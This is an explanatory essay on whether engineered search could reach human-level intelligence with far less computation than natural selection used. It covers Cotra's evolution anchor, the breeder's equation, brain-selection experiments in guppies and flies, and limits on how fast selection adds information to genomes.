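# Why engineered search could be far more efficient than natural selection at producing intelligence

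## What is being compared when evolution and engineering are both called searches?

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common in a population. Over more than half a billion years, it led from the first simple nervous systems to the human brain. Machine learning is the branch of engineering that makes software capable by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and even the largest projects take only months. Many writers on AI argue that engineers can produce human-level intelligence with far less computation than natural selection used. Evaluating this argument requires a description that fits both processes and a common unit for measuring the resources they use. It also requires specifying which saving is meant, because people often conflate several.

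The shared description is "search": any process that tries variants and keeps the better ones, whether or not anyone intends it.

### The two procedures

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* discusses at length. Individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring inherit some of those differences from their parents. In one of Darwin's illustrations, wolves with longer legs catch more prey, so fewer of them starve and they leave more long-legged young, who go through the same cycle. As an algorithm, natural selection copies an organism, varies the copy a little at random, tests it by letting it live, keeps the lines that leave offspring, and starts again. Eyes and brains result from repeating these steps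 a very large number of times, although no step includes a plan for them.

The quantity that settles which lines persist is fitness, an organism's expected number of surviving offspring. The word "expected" matters. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* reports as the consensus among philosophers of biology, fitness is a probabilistic tendency, so a very fit wolf can have bad luck and leave no young at all. One lifetime is therefore a noisy measurement of one variant. (The average is not quite the whole story either. A line that doubles every year outgrows one that alternates between multiplying by one and by three, since 2 × 2 is more than 1 × 3, though both average two.)

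A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, contains a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, engineers choose an objective, the quantity they want to improve. For a language model, this is usually how well it predicts the next word in a text. The training program runs the network on some examples, computes the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It then repeats these steps with new examples. The list of directions and amounts is called the gradient, and the procedure is called gradient descent.

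"Search" fits this a little loosely. Gradient descent doesn't breed a crowd of variants and drop the losers; it keeps one network and moves it. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, nevertheless derives both from one formula:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ stands for the traits of a population or the parameters of a network, and Δθ is the change in them over one step. The term f is the slope of performance against each trait, M rescales the step, b covers momentum and other systematic shifts, and ξ is noise. For natural selection acting on a single trait, M is the trait's variance. Suppose the leg lengths of some wolves have a variance of 4 square centimetres, and each extra centimetre adds 0.02 to relative fitness. If the young inherit leg length exactly, the average rises by 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 centimetres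 in a generation. Gradient descent likewise changes a parameter by a step size times a slope. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) makes the same point with an equation that the biologist Russell Lande published in the 1970s, which it calls "literally gradient ascent".

So evolution, like training, can be said to follow a slope, since a population's average climbs even though each mutation is random. But the shared formula doesn't show how efficient either search is. Frank says explicitly that his law divides change into parts and is not an empirical hypothesis, and the same 0.08 centimetres could take a thousand lives or a million. Efficiency depends on where the slope comes from, which in nature is births and deaths across a whole population, and in training is a calculation on a single network.

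Evolution and engineering both search by testing variants. Each test, or evaluation, is a lifetime in nature and a run or a training step on a computer. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), a paper on what human evolution implies about the feasibility of AI, observes that evaluating variants is typically the part of an evolutionary algorithm that takes the most computation. But a lifetime doesn't correspond exactly to a run or a training step. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses that biology has one learning process nested inside another. An animal's brain goes through billions of small learning steps in a life that counts as a single step of natural selection, and most of what the animal learned is lost when it dies. AI developers do not train systems that way. A training run usually starts from random parameters, unlike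 a newborn's brain, so it has to provide some of what an animal inherits from evolution as well as some of what it learns in childhood.

### Counting in FLOP

Computation is measured here in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines it legally as any operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store numbers with a fractional part. FLOP is a total, like kilometres driven, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a rate, like speed. The two are easy to confuse because some writers use "FLOPS" for the rate and others use "FLOPs" for the total.

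TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives the fastest supercomputer on its list a measured speed of 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Over a year, which is about 3 × 10^7 seconds, that comes to roughly 7 × 10^25 FLOP. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. At LineShine's speed, that much computation would take half a day, ignoring differences in numerical precision. The numbers get much larger than this, so they are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3's training and a LineShine year are nearly three orders of magnitude apart.

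How many FLOP did evolution take? The figure most people start from is the "evolution anchor", which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra worked out in 2020 as one of six reference points for a forecast of when transformative AI would become affordable. It is an estimate of all the computation done by nervous systems from the first animals with neurons up to modern humans. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out its three factors:

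| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 10^16 seconds |
| Animals alive at any one moment | 10^21 |
| Computation by the average animal | 10^4 FLOP/s |
| Product | 10^41 FLOP |

These are round numbers. Cotra dated the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, which is nearer 2 × 10^16 seconds. The average animal in the table is in effect a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous that together they perform more computation than all the large-brained animals. By her figures, the world's nematodes perform about 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform slightly less, and there were no people for nearly all of the period.

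It helps to regroup the same product by lifetimes. Suppose the average animal lived for 10^6 seconds, about twelve days. Then the history contains 10^31 lifetimes, each costing 10^10 FLOP, and LineShine could do the arithmetic of one of them in a few billionths of a second. The anchor is huge because of the number of evaluations; a single evaluation costs next to nothing. (The 10^31 is at least not absurd: Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever existed.)

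Eight years before Cotra, Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to replay a billion years of nervous systems in one year. They started from 10^19 insects, gave each the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to account for all other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons alive at once. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrophysiologically realistic one. They also mention coarser and finer models that need several orders of magnitude less or more computation. Their published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP over the one-year run. The low end is hard to reproduce, since the lowest inputs they state appear to give about 10^34 FLOP/s, and they do not explain the difference. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how finely a neuron has to be simulated,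 which is a question about brains rather than evolution.

Cotra's 10^41 is towards the lower end of that range. LineShine would need over 10^15 years to do that much computation, around a hundred thousand times the age of the universe. Nobody proposes to do this, and forecasters have mostly treated the anchor as a soft upper limit.

The anchor is an odd upper limit because it is the computation used by a single run that happened to succeed. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every evolved civilization will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, even if this happens on only one suitable planet in 10^1000. The anchor therefore can't rule out that Earth was lucky, in which case we should expect to need more computation than took place here, possibly far more.

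### The discount, and three reasons to expect one

The discount is the factor by which engineers could reduce the computation evolution used to produce comparable intelligence. If engineers needed 10^30 FLOP where evolution used 10^41, the discount would be 10^11, or eleven orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom thought it plausible that engineers could save many orders of magnitude, but they found no basis for saying whether the number was "5 or 10 or 25". The computation left after a discount of 25 orders of magnitude depends heavily on the starting figure. Cotra's total would fall to 10^16 FLOP, which on her numbers is ten seconds of one human brain. The top of Shulman and Bostrom's range would fall to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which LineShine would take a few years to perform.

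There are at least three different claims that someone who believes in a discount might be making.

1. Evolution would be cheaper if one reran it with better settings.
2. A different algorithm would be cheaper than evolution.
3. Copying what evolution has already produced is cheaper still.

The claim about settings keeps the same algorithm of copying, variation, testing and keeping what does well, but an engineer picks the population size, the mutation rate, the environment and the test. Cotra noted that the number of animals in nature depends on how many a habitat can feed, and nobody tuned it to save computation. Shulman and Bostrom list other waste that they think an engineer could avoid fairly easily: reliably lethal mutations keep recurring, a great deal of selection goes into contests between immune systems and parasites, and populations get stuck on designs that a person would see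 how to improve. They also suggest that a good test of an organism's competence might take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a whole natural lifespan. An engineer could therefore save computation by simulating fewer of the 10^31 lifetimes or by shortening each one.

On the second claim, Shulman and Bostrom say only that human evolution shows genetic algorithms are one way to produce intelligence, which leaves open whether they are the easiest. Gradient descent is the obvious alternative. Someone could accept this claim but think that tuning evolution itself would gain little, or reject it and think that tuning would gain a lot.

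Copying need not involve a better search, because a later search can simply reuse the results of an earlier one. Cotra's reference points include a "lifetime anchor", based on the computation one human brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP/s, thirty years of that is about 10^24 FLOP, seventeen orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. The gap doesn't measure how much better childhood is than natural selection at finding intelligence, because the child starts with a human genome, which took those 10^41 FLOP to produce.

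The three claims aren't independent, so one can't simply estimate a saving for each and multiply. An engineer who switches to gradient descent stops producing lethal mutations, so the saving from avoiding them can't be counted again under better settings. An engineer who copies the layout of the visual system doesn't need to search for that layout, so there is no search to speed up. Rerunning evolution on a computer could also require computation that the anchor leaves out, above all to simulate an environment for the animals to live in. Ahuja and Schmidt fairly complain that critics of the anchor rarely say whether they are estimating what evolution actually took, which is where the discount starts, or what an evolution-like simulation would take with modern technology.

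### A costly search can find a cheap machine

All of this concerns how much computation it takes to find a design, which doesn't determine how efficiently the design runs once found. The units help distinguish the two. Cotra estimates that the search that led to the human brain took a total of 10^41 FLOP, while the brain runs at a rate of 10^15 FLOP/s.

It is easy to confuse the efficiency of a search with the abilities of what it produces. *Wisdom of Nature*, an essay on human enhancement written before the current generation of AI, remarks that evolution produced brains far more complex and capable than anything engineers had designed. That was a good reason for modesty about tinkering with brains, but it is not evidence that evolution found them efficiently. People also sometimes object that a language model has to read vastly more text than a child ever hears. That may be true, but it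 compares two learners, and the child's ability to learn from so little is part of what evolution's 10^41 FLOP went to produce.

The computation needed to run a design affects the computation needed to find it, because testing a variant means running it. If an engineered network needed a thousand times as much arithmetic per second as a brain of equal ability, and everything else stayed the same, each evaluation would take a thousand times as much computation, and engineered search's advantage over evolution would shrink by three orders of magnitude.

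## How much of natural selection's work went into making animals intelligent?

Cotra's evolution anchor counts every animal's neural computation in full, regardless of why the animal survived or died. A beetle that dies of a fungal infection counts as much as one that starves because it can't find its way back to food, although only the second death has much to do with how well beetles think. If most deaths were like the first, most of the 10^41 FLOP went toward selecting for traits that an AI developer doesn't need.

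Shulman and Bostrom believe that only a small portion of selection on Earth was for intelligence. They suggest, for example, that a large part may have gone into the molecules with which cells obtain and use energy, which engineers can skip because computers run on electricity. But skipping these doesn't reduce the anchor, because it counts only what neurons do and so already leaves out the bacteria in which much of that chemistry evolved. Any reduction has to come from how selection acted on animals.

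### Why a better brain often doesn't pay

A mutation that sharpens an animal's memory tends to spread only if the gain in fitness outweighs any harm from the mutation's other effects. Brains use a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. Shulman and Bostrom add that improvements in intelligence can slow maturation, which makes an animal more likely to die before it breeds. They also point out that learning has less time to benefit an animal with a short life.

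Learning may not benefit even a long-lived animal. The biologists Mery and Kawecki summarise the usual view that variable environments favour learning, while constant and predictable ones favour fixed, inherited responses. If the same plant is always poisonous, an animal born avoiding it is better off than one that has to learn to.

The kinds of waste that Shulman and Bostrom list differ in how many FLOP they use. Many lethal mutations kill an embryo before it has a working brain, and an embryo without neurons adds nothing to the anchor. Contests between immune systems and parasites use more computation. An adult that dies of an infection has already used much of a lifetime's neural computation, and its death mainly selects among immune systems. Parasites evolve too, so the contest never ends. Shulman and Bostrom also observe that natural selection ignores statistical similarities between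 mutations. An engineer who saw ten changes to one component fail would be wary of an eleventh, but in nature the eleventh is tested like any other.

### How much slower is indirect selection?

Animal breeders have a formula for how fast a trait changes under selection, and one version of it allows for selection that acts on something else:

response per generation = i × r × h² × σ

Here σ is the trait's standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ. The selection intensity, i, is how far above average the parents are, in standard deviations, on the quantity that determines which individuals breed. Breeding from the best half of a population gives an i of about 0.8. The correlation between the trait and that quantity, which in nature is fitness, is r. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genetic differences that parents reliably pass on.

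Suppose the selection intensity (i) is 0.8 and the heritability (h²) is 0.5. When a breeder selects directly on the trait, its correlation with fitness (r) is 1, so the average moves by 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.4 standard deviations (σ) per generation. If natural selection acts on the trait and the correlation is only 0.05, the average moves by 0.02σ per generation. Moving it by one standard deviation takes the breeder two and a half generations and natural selection fifty.

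The correlation of 0.05 is an illustration, since nobody has measured the figure across the history of animals. If fitness were the sum of many independent, equally important traits, each trait's correlation with fitness would be one over the square root of the number of traits, so 0.05 corresponds to 400 traits. Competition among those 400 traits would make each one evolve only 20 times more slowly than it would alone.

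The calculation assumes that heritability and σ stay constant, that the population is large enough for luck to average out, and that selection on other traits doesn't affect this one. It also assumes that r reflects the effects of the trait itself. This could fail if, for example, well-fed animals are both more intelligent and more fertile, because their young don't inherit the benefits of the food. Most importantly, the formula describes only the reshuffling of genetic variation that a population already has, not how long the population must wait for a mutation that makes a new kind of brain circuit possible.

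Within those limits, a twentyfold difference is a reduction of 1.3 orders of magnitude. For indirectness alone to produce a reduction of five orders of magnitude, r would have to be 0.00001, and chance would then outweigh selection in all but enormous populations.

The ratio doesn't capture the case where a slightly larger brain lowers fitness as much as it raises it. Then r is zero, and average brain size stays the same, even for a million generations if the environment doesn't change. An engineer who leaves the drawbacks out of the objective can make progress where natural selection makes none, so no finite ratio describes the difference. Shulman and Bostrom add that weak selection has compounding effects, since it delays each innovation and everything that builds on it.

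### Breeding animals for brains and learning

*Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes an experiment in which biologists selected directly for brain size in guppies, small tropical fish that breed quickly. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the researchers let each pair produce at least two clutches first. They started with three groups of 75 pairs and ranked the pairs by brain weight relative to body length. They founded large-brained lines with the offspring of the top quarter and small-brained lines with the offspring of the bottom quarter. In each later generation, they bred from the offspring of the 30 most extreme pairs.

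*Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation, relative brain size differed by 15.4 per cent between the large- and small-brained guppy lines, and the number of neurons by 11.9 per cent. The team bred the two lines in opposite directions, so the gain over ordinary guppies was smaller. The large-brained lines also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring, the kind of disadvantages that would hold brain size down in the wild. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, the anthropologist Leslie Aiello said she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies, because large brains may have different disadvantages in other species.

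In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended the view that the large-brained fish were cleverer against two critics, Healy and Rowe. They cited a learning task in which large-brained females did better. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) later found, in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, that large-brained males learned the route through a maze faster. But in a test where the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size didn't predict which strategy a fish used.

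Mery and Kawecki selected fruit flies directly for their ability to learn. They offered the flies orange and pineapple jelly to lay eggs on, with bitter quinine in one of the two. Hours later they offered both flavours without quinine and bred from the eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Learning improved markedly within 20 generations. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* reports an even faster response in parasitic wasps, with gains within ten generations in all four selected lines.

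The New York Times (2008) reported that when larvae had to compete for scarce food, about half of the fast-learning flies survived, against 80 per cent of ordinary flies. The fast learners also had 15 per cent shorter lives on average. Conversely, flies that researchers had bred for long life were up to 40 per cent worse at learning. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, suggests that such trade-offs may be one reason why fruit flies have not evolved to learn as well as they could. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* (Nepoux, Babin and colleagues, 2015) found substantial heritable variation in learning among lines descended from a wild population. One would expect less of this variation to remain if natural selection had strongly and steadily favoured better learning.

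These experiments support the claim that selecting for cognition changes it quickly, but they don't show how far it could go. Over ten or twenty generations, selection acts mostly on genetic variants that the population already carried, and it isn't clear that breeding the best-learning flies for longer would produce anything close to a crow's intelligence.

### What an explicit objective can and cannot aim at

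An engineer can select for cognition without also selecting for guts, eggs or immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom propose designing the whole environment for this purpose, with intelligence tests that gradually get harder, so that every small improvement raises the score slightly. The tests would favour abstract reasoning and general problem-solving over fast instinctive reactions.

But no one can select for intelligence directly, only for a score on some test, so r is below 1 for engineers too. In the guppies, brain size was an imperfect stand-in for ability. Maze performance was a worse one in a 2025 experiment on fruit flies. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports that selecting for it left learning unchanged and altered how the flies climbed instead. If an engineer's test has a correlation of 0.5 with the ability that matters,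 the advantage over nature's 0.05 falls from twentyfold to tenfold, which is a small loss on the scale of the anchor. A test that stops tracking the ability altogether is a much bigger problem, because additional computation then improves something else.

### Recent selection in humans

Ancient DNA now allows a rough estimate of r for one population. Akbari, Barton and colleagues (2024), in *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA*, analysed 8,433 people from West Eurasia (Europe and the neighbouring Near East). The published version, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, covers 15,836 ancient people over 18,000 years. For each of 9.7 million genetic variants, the researchers tested whether its frequency moved consistently in one direction, beyond what ancestry and migration would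 predict. They attribute only about 2 per cent of all frequency change to directional selection.

Variants with strong signs of selection were 5.68 times as important for blood, immune and inflammatory traits as matched random variants, but about equally important (0.99 times) for mental, psychiatric and nervous traits. Selection could still have acted on brain-related traits, because these depend on far more variants with smaller effects, which makes selection on any one variant hard to detect.

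The team therefore also used polygenic scores, which add up the small associations between many genetic variants and a trait in people living today. Over ten thousand years, the score for intelligence-test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63, while the score for body fat fell by 1.04. Brain volume showed no signal.

At about 27 years per generation, ten thousand years is about 370 generations, so the intelligence score rose by 0.002 standard deviations per generation. With a selection intensity of 0.8, the breeder's equation implies a correlation of 0.0025 between the score and fitness. Heritability can be left out of the equation because a polygenic score is calculated directly from DNA. This correlation makes natural selection about 400 times slower than direct selection on the same score, which would be a discount of 2.6 orders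 of magnitude. The change was not steady, though. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, the geneticist David Reich, whose laboratory ran the study, describes selection between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago as equivalent to about two standard deviations per ten thousand years. Even then, the correlation with fitness would have been below 0.01.

Researchers dispute whether these figures measure intelligence. The trend is probably not an artefact of migration. The team's correction removed a spurious rise in the score for height, and the schooling result held up when they used variant effects estimated in East Asia, whose population history is separate. Family-based studies, which separate the effects of a person's own genes from those of the home their parents provide, gave weaker support. But there were no intelligence tests or schools for most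 of the period, and the variants overlap heavily with those that affect diabetes risk. Reich notes that the schooling score is closely tied to the age at which women have their first child, and speculates that selection may have favoured planning or delayed gratification. In Iceland over the past century, selection has acted against the variants associated with more schooling.

*Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* (Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, 2021) makes the more general objection that genetic effects are entangled with the culture in which researchers measure them, so they may not carry over to other societies and times. A variant that helps a child through school today may not have helped a Bronze Age herder think. Some writers have nevertheless used the scores to argue for innate differences in intelligence between racial groups. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes*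 (2026) replies that family studies, tests of how well scores transfer between populations, and corrections for population structure all count against that claim. Because genetic effects are entangled with culture, the true r for cognition could be lower or higher than 0.0025.

### Where selection for cognition may have been strong

Intelligence may also have mattered much more in some lineages than an average over all animals suggests. When animals compete with their own kind for rank or mates, their rivals become cleverer as they do, so further gains in intelligence remain useful. Predators and prey can drive each other's intelligence up in the same way. In its review of earlier work, *Divergence in brain size and brain region volumes across wild guppy populations* lists complex habitats and ways of foraging among the pressures that can enlarge brains, sometimes one region at a time.

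Shulman observes that octopuses, crows and elephants evolved their intelligence from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm, which also suggests that selection for cognition has been strong enough to matter more than once. He allows that this ancestor may have had an unusually extensible nervous system, in which case the three lineages would not be fully independent evidence.

A deeper disagreement is over what counts as selection for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom treat a highly optimised visual system as something an engineer could do without. But nearly every animal with a brain has had to perceive its surroundings and control its body, and these abilities may make up much of intelligence, with abstract reasoning a late and fairly small addition. If so, selection favours intelligence when a hawk catches more prey because it judges distances better. The relevant r might then be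 nearer 0.5 than 0.05, in which case selecting directly for intelligence would save a factor of two.

Counting only the step from apes to humans would exclude far more of evolution's work. By Shulman and Bostrom's figures, all the humans alive at any one time before agriculture had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them, less than one ten-millionth of the roughly 10^25 in the animal kingdom. But engineers could reduce their search by those seven orders of magnitude only if they started with something as capable as an ape and knew in advance that apes were the right lineage to develop.

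## How quickly can natural selection build up useful information in a genome?

The breeder's equation gives the speed at which selection can change one trait. Since the 1950s, biologists have also tried to calculate a limit on how much a species can gain per generation across all its traits. One well-known answer is about one bit per generation. If that is right, natural selection accumulates useful information extremely slowly, and the useful genetic changes in the human lineage since it split from chimpanzees would fit in a small text file. Other calculations put the limit thousands of times higher.

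### What counts as a bit

A bit is the information needed to halve a set of possibilities. Each position in a DNA molecule holds one of four bases, so specifying a base takes two bits. The human genome has about 3 billion positions, so it could hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, but much of the sequence is random. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) measures the information that selection put there by comparing how evolution would turn out over many reruns with and without selection. If selection fixes the same base at n positions in every rerun, it has put 2n bits into the genome, while positions where the base varies at random between reruns hold none.

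Usually selection only tilts the odds, and the general measure allows for that:

D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ)

Here φ is the probability of an outcome without selection, ψ is its probability with selection, and the sum runs over all outcomes. If a position has two variants that are equally likely without selection, and selection makes one of them certain, D is 1 bit. If selection makes one variant only 60 per cent likely, D is 0.6 × log₂(1.2) + 0.4 × log₂(0.8), or about 0.03 bits.

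Useful information can enter a genome only through differences in who leaves offspring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, gives an example in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two parents have 16 children and the population stays the same size, on average two of the children survive to breed. Choosing one in eight is three successive halvings, so it supplies at most three bits, and fewer if some of the deaths are due to chance.

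### Haldane's cost of selection

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated how many deaths natural selection needs to replace one variant of a gene with a better one. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) describes his argument and how later biologists interpreted it. For the better variant to take over, carriers of the old one have to die, or fail to breed, more often than they would have with the new one. Haldane called these extra deaths selective deaths. He found that the total for one replacement hardly depends on the size of the advantage. With a bigger advantage, more carriers of the old variant die in each generation, but the replacement takes fewer generations.

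For organisms with one copy of each gene, the total number of selective deaths is about −ln(p₀) times the population size, where p₀ is the new variant's starting frequency. If one individual in 10,000 has the variant at the start, the replacement takes 9.2 times the population size in selective deaths. Organisms with two copies of each gene, such as humans, need about twice as many, and Haldane used a cautious figure of 30 times the population. He also guessed that most species could sustain selective deaths of only about a tenth of the population per generation. At that rate, a species can complete one replacement every 300 generations on average, although several may be under way at once.

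Later work raised this limit. Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one that carried every beneficial variant then spreading, but such an individual almost never exists. In 1970 Warren Ewens instead used the best individual likely to exist in a population of a million, and got one replacement about every 20 generations for variants with a 1 per cent advantage. A year later, Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein separately derived a limit that needs no ideal individual and depends only on how many surplus offspring a population produces. Replacements must be at least −ln(p₀)/ln(k) generations apart, where p₀ is the variant's starting frequency and k is the number of offspring per adult left after deaths unrelated to selection. Haldane's 10 per cent corresponds to k = 1.1, which gives a spacing of 97 generations. If k were 2, the spacing would be 13.

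The speed limit therefore depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure, which Haldane based on very limited data. Matheson and colleagues checked it against experimental data on 517 genetic lines of thale cress, a small weed, grown in eight combinations of place, watering and crowding. The share of deaths due to selection ranged from 8.5 per cent to 95 per cent. Wild plants probably die of bad luck more often than these potted ones, but the result still removes most of the reason to treat 300 generations as a law. The team also concluded that no general formula for a speed limit exists when selection acts at more than one stage of life.

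In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), the geneticist Motoo Kimura used Haldane's work on selective deaths to calculate how quickly selection adds information to a genome. He defined the information in a genetic change as the negative logarithm of its probability of arising by chance. On this definition, a variant that spreads from one in 10,000 individuals to the whole population adds log₂(10,000), or 13.3 bits. This spread requires selective deaths equal to 9.2 times the population, or 0.69 times the population per bit. Kimura estimated that a species can sustain selective deaths of 0.199 times its population per generation, which is enough to add 0.29 bits. He estimated that selection had accumulated around 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, since the start of the Cambrian period 500 million years ago.

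A single DNA position can hold only two bits because there are four possible bases. Kimura counts 13.3 bits for the replacement in his example because he measures from the variant's starting frequency instead. People in this debate often mean different things by "bit", which explains some of their disagreement.

### Worden's one bit and MacKay's thousands

In 1995 Robert Worden published the limit of roughly one bit per generation. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden 2022) restates it: in the long run, a species whose pairs have N offspring on average can't gain more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation. Four offspring allow 1 bit and sixteen allow 3. Worden counts information in bodies and behaviour rather than in DNA, so a population that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit. The immune system, the gut and the brain must share this total.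 Worden argued that sexual reproduction doesn't raise the limit, though he accepts that his proof wasn't rigorous.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay got a very different answer from a simple model. In the model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. A random genome has on average G/2 good positions, with a standard deviation of √G/2. The fitter half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the whole population, as in the breeding example earlier, so selection raises the average by about 0.4√G. For a genome with 10⁸ positions, that is a gain of about 4,000 in one generation. Sexual reproduction then recombines the parents' genomes, which restores most of the spread, so the next generation can gain nearly as much.

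Without recombination, a child is a copy of one parent with a few new mutations. Good mutations that arise in different families can't come together in one descendant, and MacKay found that the information gained drops to about 1 bit per generation. Andrews and Salzberg, in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, generalised MacKay's models to help explain when genetic algorithms, which recombine candidate solutions, do better than methods that improve one candidate by random changes.

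Good positions aren't quite the same as bits, however. After one generation of MacKay's selection, each of the 100 million positions has a 50.004 per cent chance of being good, up from 50. Measured by D, these biases add up to about half a bit, which is within Worden's limit. The advantage of sex appears over time, because D grows with the square of the bias. After a hundred generations the total is a few thousand bits, an average of tens of bits per generation, and the rate is still rising.

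### Is additive fitness absurd?

Worden's main objection is that MacKay adds up the contributions of different genes to fitness. Worden argues that fitness is at least multiplicative, so a single gene that contributes zero can reduce the total to zero. A protein's function depends on how the whole chain folds, a cycle of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme is missing, and an eye or a brain needs many parts that fit together.

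He is right about the zeros. But when the factors are positive, multiplying them makes little difference to MacKay's result. Only rank decides which individuals survive in his model, and ranking them by a product gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the factors' logarithms. More complicated interactions don't necessarily undermine the result either. Barton argues in *How does epistasis influence the response to selection?* that the standard model of traits influenced by many genes of small effect still works when genes interact, provided that selection on each gene is weak compared with the effects of chance.

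Worden also gives the example of a fish evolving a sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 per cent. The right combination would arise by chance in only about one fish in 10¹², so the organ has to evolve gradually, say in ten stages of 4 bits. Each stage adds 2 per cent to fitness and takes about 130 generations to spread from one-sixteenth of the population to half. All ten stages therefore take 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the time for the mutations to arise. Worden says he can't think of a way that sex would speed up this spread.

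But his ten stages run one after another. If improvements don't depend on each other, a sexual population can spread many at once. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* gives an example in which the average individual carries 100 variants that increase some trait, and the average survivor of selection carries 108. The survivors' offspring inherit the whole gain in one generation. Worden's arithmetic seems about right for an organ whose parts are useful only in a certain order. MacKay's is a better guide to adjusting thousands of existing quantities, such as how long each region of the brain keeps growing.

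MacKay's model leaves out the wait for good mutations, which matters more than its omission of interactions. In the model, half of all positions are good at the start, and the population already contains nearly every improvement it needs. The model also recombines genomes very thoroughly. In real chromosomes, neighbouring genes usually pass to offspring together, so a good variant often gets stuck next to a worse one. Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, calculated that this limits replacements to roughly one per centimorgan every 200 generations. A centimorgan is a stretch of chromosome with a 1 per cent chance of recombination per generation, and the human genome has about 3,500 of them. That would allow 17 or 18 replacements per generation, or about 35 bits at two bits each, which is far below MacKay's thousands but well above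 1.

### Holding on to information

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky adopted the limit of one bit per generation for mammals and tried to work out how much information selection can maintain against copying errors. It takes about one death to remove one harmful mutation. Mammals miscopy about one base in 10⁸ per generation, so he reasoned that one bit of selection could protect 10⁸ bases, which hold 25 megabytes.

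Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to confirm this, but the results didn't match. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information a population could support was proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate, which might allow the whole human genome to be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but kept the figure of one bit per generation, partly because nobody observes species gaining thousands of bits per generation. The simulations don't settle the argument between Worden and MacKay, because they tested how much information a population can keep rather than how fast it can gain more.

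Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* offers an explanation for Wei Dai's result. It imagines a geneticist in prison who can send messages only by selectively breeding flies. Her colleague outside catches one fly, sequences its genome and decodes the message. With a mutation rate of u, the longest possible message is proportional to 1/u² if the flies reproduce sexually, but only to 1/u times the logarithm of the population size if they reproduce asexually. Reaching the 1/u² limit requires an extremely long genome in which selection barely influences any one position. At a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, the genome would have to be many thousands of times longer than ours, so genome length probably limits a sexual species before mutation does.

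### A bound that covers both cases

Hledík and colleagues proved a ceiling on the information that a population can gain in one generation:

gain ≤ k × P × C

P is the population size. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequally individuals reproduce. It is the sum of x·w·log₂(w) over all genetic types, where x is a type's share of the population and w is its fitness relative to the average. If half the population has no offspring and the other half has twice the average number, C is 1 bit.

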